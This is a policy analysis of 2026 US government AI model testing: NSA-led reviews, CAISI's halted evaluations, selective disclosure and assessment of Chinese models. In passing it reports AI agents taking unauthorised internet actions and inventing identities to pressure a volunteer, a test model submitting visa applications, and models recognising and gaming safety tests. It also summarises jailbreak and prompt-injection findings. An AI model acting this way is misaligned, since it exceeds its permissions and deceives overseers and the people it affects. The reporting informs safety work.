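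Sanders also writes that any threshold forces officials to choose between keeping it fixed and raising it. A fixed threshold will cover more and more models as other developers catch up. By August, OpenAI and others had models with hacking skills similar to those of the first Mythos, so a threshold just below Mythos would already have covered several companies' models. Officials could raise the threshold to keep the number manageable, but then models as strong as the one that had alarmed them in April would escape extra testing. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot tell which option officials have chosen.

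Developers may find it hard to refuse even the voluntary part. Caleb Withers, also of CNAS, thinks they will consider how the government can reward or punish them, since it had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Pentagon. The Next Web argues that the secret benchmark, the undisclosed threshold and the 30-day preview amount to a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge.

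The order also leaves large gaps. It covers hacking but not biological weapons, and it applies only to models that a company releases. A developer could use a very capable model in its own research for months without triggering the 30-day provision. Sanders fears that this will encourage companies to keep more of their best models internal, and that the government would learn less about them as a result.

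### What NSPM-11 adds

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on how the military, the intelligence agencies and other security bodies should use AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out four "pillars" of adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under these, agencies should get the most advanced models without delay, adapt commercial products where they can, ensure that the models are reliable and that no supplier can switch them off, and obey privacy and surveillance laws. The memorandum also requires the intelligence agencies to study foreign AI, and requires departments to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, with limited exceptions.

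NSPM-11 implicitly weakened CAISI's position. It replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum, under which CAISI was the main channel to developers and received other agencies' test results, and it has no such provisions. Trump addressed the new memorandum to fifteen officials, including the head of the government's personnel office, but not to the Commerce Secretary.

Section 4(c) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The agencies were to work through the NSA's AI Security Center, mainly to protect American models from theft, including through distillation attacks.

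The agencies may share threat intelligence with these companies, test models alongside them, help vet their staff, improve security at data centres and carry out research that no company could do alone. The June order mainly moves models from companies to the government, but section 4(c) lets companies receive help in return. For example, if the NSA learned that a foreign intelligence service was trying to place someone in an AI laboratory, it could warn the company and help it check applicants.

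These partnerships would give companies a good reason to cooperate with the NSA, and CAISI has little of comparable value to offer them. But every item on the list is optional. Agencies also need to coordinate their approaches to companies only "when practicable", so a developer could easily hear from three agencies about the same threat. The memorandum also gave the NSA and the director of national intelligence until October 3 to propose standard methods for testing AI used in national security. They are to publish these methods "where appropriate", so civilian testers may never see some of them.

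### How much of the programme is running

Some developers were sharing their models with the government before the framework existed. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in late June OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for review, and that the White House was urging Meta to do the same. Some of these reviews may have taken place under CAISI's older agreements, so they do not show that the NSA's process had begun.

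Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that on August 3 a White House official said the framework had been "complete by the deadline", but would not describe it or say when companies would start using it. The next day, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that only companies in the process would see the details, so American allies did not know what it contained either. By September federal agencies faced a lawsuit over how little they had disclosed about the tests, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). The White House had still not released the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

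There seems to be little reason to keep the whole framework secret. The benchmark's tasks need protection, but publishing a company's right to reply or the rules on who may keep a copy of its model would not help a hacker. On the day officials briefed the companies in private, Britain's AISI published an embarrassing account of its own tests. AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, and one had invented online identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code.

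The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, gave the clearest official comment on the agency's role later in August, when he told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He said there were many conversations with developers, but did not name them or say whether the agency had received an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean using a model on a company's servers, installing it on government servers or using it to test the security of classified networks. Only some of these uses would involve testing the model itself. Kosiba's remarks show that the NSA wanted more models, but not that the programme was fully working.

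The framework excludes open-weight models, as the White House told developers on August 4. Cairncross was meanwhile telling a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas that he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. He argued that regulation would "strangle" the industry and be out of date within 48 hours. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* notes that the exclusion raises questions about how the government will assess the risks of models it wants to promote.

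A practical argument for excluding open-weight models is that many of the strongest are Chinese, and their developers would not hand them to the NSA. The agency can also download an open model on the day of its release without anyone's permission. But early testing matters most for these models, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded, while a company can correct or withdraw a closed model. If AISI's estimate of the gap holds, open models could have begun to match Mythos in August, when the programme was starting.

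The cost of the testing is also unclear. The largest published figure is the $9 billion that the White House approved for spy agencies to buy computer chips, in response to a secret request, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The figure is not an estimate of testing costs, because the chips are meant to let the agencies make full use of the latest models, although testers could use them too. It is about 900 times CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. A one-off purchase and a yearly budget are not directly comparable, but the difference helps explain why Commerce struggled to keep the lead.

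The strongest evidence that the NSA is using its new position appeared on December 6, when VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and likens this to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or explain what the companies had to change.

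If the report is right, the programme is stricter in practice than it appears from the order. A developer may agree to a delay because the testers have found a real danger, or because it fears losing government contracts or facing new export controls. Neither the public nor a rival that wants to know whether it is being treated the same way can tell which happened. Delaying a dangerous model may well be right, but officials who can do it in secret do not have to defend the decision.

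### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September the White House issued another executive order on AI and announced a voluntary accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump, who has tried to rename AI "super intelligence", called the accord "morally binding".

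On October 4 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

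Neither list includes anyone from the Commerce Department. Cairncross did not get the evaluation centre he wanted inside ODNI, at least not publicly, but ODNI's director now leads the government's work on AI. VandeHei reasonably infers that the NSA's hidden part in AI safety "almost certainly" influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency.

At its first official meeting on October 15, the force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027. Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). Clayton and Cairncross run a working group to carry out the accord. Sacks is leading a study of AI's risks, which covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological dangers and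 the control of models. The study could fill some of the gaps in the June order, which dealt only with hacking.

The meeting did not cover new laws or rules. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force is focusing on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly, and that Clayton's leadership has so far been well received in Washington. Clayton said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The force's leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

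Michael's committee has the job most relevant to information sharing, which is to develop ways for companies to warn the government early about break-ins, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that defeat a model's safeguards). But companies that send these warnings directly to Michael's staff at the Pentagon, rather than through DHS, may lose the protection from lawsuits that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers. The simplest solution would be to have DHS receive the reports and copy them to the force, although jailbreaks that endanger no computer system might still fall outside the act.

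Private contact with the companies soon gave the government an early warning about encryption. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help to break the encryption protecting the internet. The companies had not broken it, VandeHei reports, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

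In early December the NSA publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption and issued guidelines for doing so. On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption in use. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The White House circulated their statement with one from Clayton praising cooperation between the companies and the government.

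CAISI also heard the companies' warnings, so the civilian institute has kept some access. But the NSA was the obvious agency to judge them, because few other bodies know as much about breaking codes. It also had a conflict of interest, since a weakness the companies had found might help it read foreign messages until someone fixed it. In this case the agency told the public to move to stronger encryption, the opposite of what it had almost certainly done with Dual EC. It is less clear whether it could have warned people months earlier.

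## The order to stop publishing US model evaluations

On June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump gave the NSA the lead in testing AI models' hacking abilities, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. CAISI has since published assessments of Chinese models, but by early December there was no sign that it had published a separate evaluation of an American one.

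### What officials ordered

The pause was supposed to last while the government carried out Trump's June 2 order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's story. The Journal's sources were several unnamed people familiar with the matter (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The instruction is not public, so outsiders don't know its wording or whether it covered foreign models.

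Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling the Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". Members of Congress from both parties later wrote to officials about the report, and no one has publicly denied it. The story is therefore probably right. CAISI's publications are weak evidence for it, because CAISI had published very little about American models before June either.

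The Journal linked the pause to fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Rivalry may also have contributed. Some officials thought Trump's order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing, and Cairncross had wanted a new evaluation centre inside ODNI.

### Forty evaluations completed, a handful published

CAISI had completed more than 40 model evaluations by May 2026. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) incorrectly reports that CAISI had published that many. Some of the completed evaluations were of unreleased models, and CAISI promises developers confidentiality.

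The public total is far smaller. NIST's list of CAISI news includes September 2025 and May 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek's models. The list is incomplete, since it omits *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which covers another Chinese model. The only listed evaluation devoted to an American model is a joint test with the British institute from late 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

The pause therefore interrupted a small number of reports, mostly about Chinese products. The greater loss was the reports CAISI might have written next. It had just signed agreements with three more American developers and could have told the public much more about their models.

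### How a detailed result can help attackers

Suppose CAISI tests three American models and finds that one breaks into hospital networks twice as reliably as the others, and that its safeguards fail when a user pretends to be a repair technician. Criminals who read the full report would learn which model to pay for and what to type. They could act on it the same afternoon, while the developer might need a week to fix the safeguards and hospitals might need months to repair their networks.

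Secrecy can also improve the tests, because a developer will be more willing to hand over a version of its model that has no safeguards if it knows an embarrassing score will stay private.

But the security case for withholding every result is fairly weak, even though the case for withholding dangerous details is strong. The exact words that defeat a safeguard would help almost any attacker, as would details of an unrepaired software flaw. An overall score would help much less. In July CAISI used ExploitBench, a set of hacking tasks that Carnegie Mellon University had already made public, so a capable criminal group could run it too.

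### Who needs the results

People who depend on a model can suffer from a secret finding without learning what it was. The June order that barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cited a security concern that the Commerce Department did not disclose. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Five Democratic senators recounted the episode in an August 3 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), noting that the concern was later attributed to a "narrow jailbreak finding" and that the restrictions ended after eighteen days.

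A hospital that used Fable 5 could not have known whether to wait a day or find another supplier. The senators warned that such uncertainty might drive customers to Chinese models. Allied governments have a similar problem when they decide whether their hospitals should use an American model, because they may not see the test results either.

Voters also need some test results to judge how well the government is handling AI. ABC News compares AI testing with the crash tests of the US road safety agency, which publishes its data. Americans voted in the November 2026 midterm elections without any comparable official results for American AI models.

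Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. A reader who knows some statistics can work out from this that the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. A minister who heard only that the model "can attack company networks" would not know how uncertain the result was.

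Public trust in officials matters most when they report a reassuring result from a secret test. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that staff cuts, contradictory policies and openness to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's oversight of AI. People who accept this argument will not believe officials who say a company's model passed a test nobody else can see.

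### Letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on June 26. He cited the Journal's article as his source for the order. Budd supported the NSA's role in testing, but he argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and steers businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He asked the officials to let CAISI continue its work and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". His letter did not include a list of questions or set a deadline.

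Democrats asked more pointed questions. In an August 13 letter, Representative Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked the Commerce Secretary to provide the "specific justifications" for blocking CAISI's reports by September 1 (Khanna, 2026). The five senators asked how a company could challenge a decision about its model and whether independent experts could take part in the NSA's benchmarking. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

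None of these letters has received a public reply, though officials may have answered in private. In November, the Associated Press asked the White House specific questions about CAISI and received only a general statement about the president's AI plans.

The administration has also resisted disclosing the rules for its tests. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for records of the secret testing framework, and in September the government gave it 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, called them "very partly" revealing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group.

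### What CAISI published after June

NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the first new evaluation, appeared on July 17, less than six weeks after the Journal's story. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's AISI followed on July 23, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. ABC News's report in November that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad. However, Khanna complained that the new reports on Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, which CAISI was supposed to study under the president's AI plan.

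American models appear in these reports only for comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment names GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 as models of similar ability. The Kimi K3 assessment says that the best American models, with their safeguards switched off, completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack. A hospital could learn from these reports that the threat is serious, but not which company's model is the most dangerous or how well its safeguards work.

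Security concerns alone do not easily explain why the order applied to US models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. If officials mainly feared telling attackers which model to use, they would have had more reason to suppress this report than one about a closed American model, whose developer can watch for misuse.

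Confidentiality is a better explanation, because CAISI can test an open-weight model without promising its developer anything. Politics may matter too, since a harsh report on a Chinese model doesn't hurt American companies' sales. The Kimi K3 results would also have been hard to suppress, because AISI had helped produce them and also published them.

CAISI's other publications since June contain advice. One is the guidance of October 20, written with the NSA and other bodies, on AI agents that act outside their users' intentions during tests. Such an agent might, for example, use a network without permission, move sensitive data, or exploit a flaw to break into a system (NSA 2026). The guidance sets out ten practices meant to help organisations prepare for, contain and report such incidents. These are useful to a company running its own tests, but they don't describe how any particular model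 behaves.

On November 24 CAISI released a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra help that AI gives someone doing a task. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 22, 2027. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses one way to measure uplift, the randomised trial. For example, researchers might give 60 beginners a harmless laboratory task and let a random half use a model. If 12 of the 30 with the model succeed and 6 of the 30 without it do, the estimated uplift is 20 percentage points, though a gap that size in so small a trial could easily be due to chance.

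A government could publish an uplift figure without revealing which step of the task the model made easier. Even if some of the later results stay secret, inviting comments on the method also lets outsiders find faults in it, which they can't do with the NSA's classified benchmark.

Another part of NIST may eventually publish more about American models. In July it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models' performance in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). But performance grades can't replace tests of whether a model could help an attacker.

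Judging by public evidence, evaluations of American models have not resumed. The official reason for the pause may no longer apply, because the White House said on August 3 that the testing framework was complete. Meanwhile, Britain's institute, AISI, has continued to publish. The UK government says AISI's findings inform its work with companies and national security partners and give the public proof of what it does.

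### Ways to publish part of a result

Officials have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In the hospital example, the quickest would be a tearline. Officials might use it to warn hospitals that some current models can break into a common type of hospital network, and to list the connections to close. This would protect more patients than a secret report. But a hospital manager with a small budget would want to know how strong the evidence was, and tearlines often leave that out.

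Delaying publication makes sense when someone can fix the danger. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. CAISI could likewise wait to publish its full report on a weak safeguard until the developer had fixed it. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos shows how useful a delay can be. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, report that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar.

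A delay needs a fixed end date and a written justification for any extension. Otherwise the secrecy can become permanent, as may be happening with the June pause. Open-weight models also limit how long a delay is useful. If AISI's estimate of how far they lag behind closed models is right, a secret about what a closed model can do will lose much of its value within a year.

Officials could also publish a simple rating, such as "high" for hacking ability and "weak" for safeguards, while keeping the method secret. A hospital could use these ratings to compare suppliers. But a company could not contest a bad rating, just as it cannot contest the NSA's secret label, and the public could not tell whether officials had rated a favoured company too generously. Publishing the method while keeping the test questions secret would solve much of this problem.

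Briefings to cleared company staff can include details a public rating leaves out. They work best when only the developer needs to act, for example by strengthening a safeguard. The hospitals would still hear nothing, since few employ anyone with a clearance. Large developers would also benefit more than small ones, which may have no cleared staff.

Outside experts with clearances, such as a panel of university scientists, could repeat a sample of the NSA's tests, read the full results and publish a page on whether the conclusions were sound. This is close to what the five senators asked about. The experts would depend on the government for their clearances, so they might hesitate to embarrass it. Congress could reduce that pressure by choosing some of the panel and giving its members fixed terms.

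These methods work better together because each leaves somebody out. For the hospital finding, CAISI could brief the developer on the first day and send hospitals a tearline the same week. After 90 days, it could publish the full results, except for anything that would still help attackers. It could then have the panel check what it had withheld.

### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

The United States tried selective disclosure on a large scale before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In December 2021, officials released an estimate that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, along with satellite photographs of the forces near the border. In January they said that Russia had sent agents to stage an attack on its own allies in eastern Ukraine as an excuse for war. In early February they described a Russian plan for a fake video with corpses and actors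 playing mourners. They published these conclusions quickly but kept most of their sources secret.

The warnings did not stop the invasion, but they probably made it harder for Russia to blame Ukraine, because journalists and foreign governments were already expecting a staged excuse. They also gave allies time to prepare sanctions. Nobody outside the Russian government knows whether Russia abandoned the fake video because of the disclosure.

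Many people didn't believe the warnings, partly because American claims about Iraq's weapons had been wrong in 2003. When a reporter asked for evidence of the fake video, a State Department spokesman could offer little beyond the government's own statement. French intelligence analysts saw many of the same troops but thought an invasion would cost Russia too much. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. American officials were right about the attack but badly underestimated Ukraine's army, and many expected Kyiv to fall within days.

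The claims about troops were easier to believe because private companies sold satellite photographs of the same fields. Outsiders can also check a warning about an AI model once the model is on sale. CAISI could publish a harmless version of its hospital test, such as a break-in to a practice network, for university researchers to run. Almost nobody outside the government and the developer could run the test on an unreleased model, so the public would have to rely on the reputation of whoever issued the warning.

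## Assessing Chinese AI with public tests and secret intelligence

CAISI kept publishing reports on Chinese models after the pause of June 2026, so anyone can read how those models compare with American ones. But CAISI can test only what a Chinese company lets outsiders use. The United States needs other evidence, some of it secret, to find out what the company is training now or what the Chinese government wants from it. Secret reports can give earlier warning but are harder to check. Such reports badly misled American leaders about Soviet missiles around 1960 and about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

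### What the public tests have found

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the hacking and programming tasks than the best DeepSeek model. That December, NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was only modestly better than DeepSeek's models.

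In 2026 CAISI began to express the gap in months, using item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulty together, as if the models were pupils and the tasks were exam questions. This puts models that attempted different tasks on one scale, so CAISI can look up when an American model reached the same level as a Chinese one. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 800, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50 percent chance of solving.

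CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability. In hacking, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier. Britain's AISI got a similar result from its own tests, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2 equalled Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks, so AISI puts the lag at four to seven months.

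The two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, in July. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models got past step 28. The institutes also asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so with about 20 of the flaws. NIST cautions that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack.

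Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, narrowed the gap again. CAISI rated it the best open-weight model for hacking. The security company Irregular found that it could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic put GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos and got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts with simple tricks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the findings from CAISI and Irregular support Anthropic's main point about the model's ability.

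Some of CAISI's findings went out of date within a year. In 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American ones to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they worked on. By July 2026, none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried could hijack GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. In 2025, an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35 percent less, but the later DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks.

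### Objections to the tests

DeepSeek's own figures show V4 Pro level with American models two months older, while CAISI found a gap of eight months. CAISI attributes the difference to its choice of tasks, some of which are private. On public mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent, about the same as GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another computer language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro on the public tasks, even by accident, so the private result is probably the better guide. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the scores. But outsiders can't inspect the private tasks to check that they are fair.

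Easy tests may also explain why China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent. If nearly every model gets nearly every question right, the scores will be close even when one model is far better at hard tasks.

The lag in months also depends on how CAISI weights the subjects it tests. It gave five subjects equal weight when it assessed V4 Pro, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking can get the same score as one with the opposite strengths. For a hospital worried about ransomware, GLM-5.2's four-month lag in hacking matters more than its six-month lag overall.

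A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. This casts more doubt on tests of a model's conduct than on tests of its skill, since recognising a test doesn't give a model the ability to solve a hard problem.

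The most serious objection concerns CAISI's purpose. On the release of the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear "that American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The mandate NIST publishes for CAISI includes working for American dominance of international AI standards. A buyer in Brazil might reasonably wonder whether CAISI would ever report that a Chinese model was the better choice. CAISI's results have proved more credible than the political rhetoric, because CAISI credited Chinese models with rapid progress in 2026 and AISI got similar results. CAISI could remove much of the remaining doubt by publishing equally detailed reports on American models.

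### What tests miss

Even a perfect test of a released model would leave five important questions unanswered. Public records and American companies can provide part of the answer to each.

| Question | Evidence from public or company sources | What usually takes spies or interception |
|---|---|---|
| How good is a model still in training? | Research papers, job adverts, remarks by staff | Internal test results |
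| What will the company train next? | Share prospectuses, new buildings, equipment orders | Budgets, schedules and government instructions |
| How many advanced chips does it have? | Satellite images, customs data, chipmakers' accounts | Smuggled chips, or chips rented under another name |
| Has it copied an American model? | Suspicious accounts, unusually similar answers | Who ordered the copying, and whether anyone stole the model itself |
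| What does the Chinese government intend? | Laws, speeches, procurement notices | Orders to its hackers and armed forces |

Satellite images are most useful for estimating chip supply. Analysts can measure a data centre's cooling equipment and power lines, estimate how much electricity it can use, and divide by what each chip needs. If a site can draw 100 megawatts and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including its cooling, the site can power about 67,000 chips. The images don't show whether the owner has installed that many, or whether the owner is using them to train a model or serve customers.

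Company records help analysts assess a developer's training plans. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its revenue had doubled every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's report on GLM-5.2. Its market value rose about tenfold in the six months after the listing, so it can probably raise money for much larger training runs. DeepSeek is privately owned and publishes no comparable accounts.

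Independent analysts combine such evidence into forecasts. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation. The crackdown could matter a great deal if Chinese developers depend on distillation to copy American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's results, but test scores can't prove it. An American company might notice thousands of accounts sending similar questions without learning who had paid for them. An intercepted message between managers could show whether a Chinese developer was responsible.

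Public rules give only hints about a government's intentions. In October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would ban exports of tools that generate malicious code and restrict exports of tools that find software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The proposal suggests that officials consider these tools dangerous or valuable, but it doesn't show whether Chinese intelligence officers plan to use them against foreign hospitals.

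Secret sources have the biggest advantage over public tests when a model hasn't been released. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced it would delay the downloadable version of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. A source inside the company might have given defenders months of notice instead of two weeks. But such sources are rare, and an agency would need several, because *Red Lines* (2026), a risk assessment of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models.

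### What NSPM-11 tells the intelligence agencies to do

Section 4(e) of NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, tells the director of national intelligence to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies". The order covers everything from chips and data centres to finished applications, as well as foreign AI policies that threaten American security or competitiveness. The Secretary of State must develop a strategy for working with allies on these threats and sharing the director's findings with them "as appropriate". Unlike many other parts of the memorandum, section 4(e) has no deadline.

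It doesn't mention CAISI either, although CAISI's mandate also includes assessing foreign AI and international competition. The director could therefore send an analysis of a Chinese company to Australia before anyone showed it to the American scientists who test that company's models. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 lists only CAISI's own tests and the developer's published results as sources. An unclassified report would leave out intelligence, so readers can't tell from the list whether its writers had seen any.

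### One source counted twice

Suppose American analysts think there is a 10 percent chance that a Chinese company is close to building a model that can break into power stations unaided. An engineer at the company then tells the CIA that it is. Suppose a source like this would say so in 80 percent of cases where it was true and 20 percent where it was false. Out of 100 companies in this position, 10 would be close, and sources would report 8 of them. Sources would also wrongly report 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of the 26 reports would be right, so the chance that this one is right is about 31 percent.

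A second report of the same quality from an independent source would raise the figure to 64 percent. But if the second report comes from an allied agency that spoke to the same engineer, it contains no new evidence, and the figure should stay at 31 percent. An analyst who doesn't know the reports share a source will raise it to 64 percent anyway, and may raise it to 88 percent if the engineer's story then appears in a newspaper. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. It could change policy, because a president who would order a closer watch on the company at 31 percent may tell American developers to skip their safety tests and hurry at 88 percent.

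Secrecy makes it easier to mistake two reports from one source for independent confirmation. Tearlines leave out the source, so a reader with two of them can't tell whether they come from one person or two. The agency could add a sentence saying whether the information shares a source with earlier reports. Readers of public tests can make the same mistake. AISI and CAISI both published the Kimi K3 results, but the results come from one joint evaluation, so the second publication doesn't confirm the first.

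Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence relied heavily on a source code-named Curveball, an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in lorries. Germany passed almost 100 of his reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, but American officers could not question him properly. In February 2003 the Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the United Nations that four sources had described the mobile laboratories. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had based their judgement about the laboratories almost entirely on Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled another of the four a fabricator, but the warning did not reach everyone who used his claims. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

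Besides double counting, analysts trusted the man too much. If a report is only one and a half times as likely when its claim is true as when it is false, it should raise a 10 percent estimate to about 14 percent, not 31. Satellite images also cast doubt on his account by showing a wall across the route he said the lorries took through one building. Some analysts guessed that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. UN inspectors visited the site in February 2003 and found no sign of the laboratories, but the invasion went ahead in March.

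### The missile gap

Analysts can also overestimate a rival's strength because they know too little about it. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American agencies had few ways to check, and in 1958 they forecast that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

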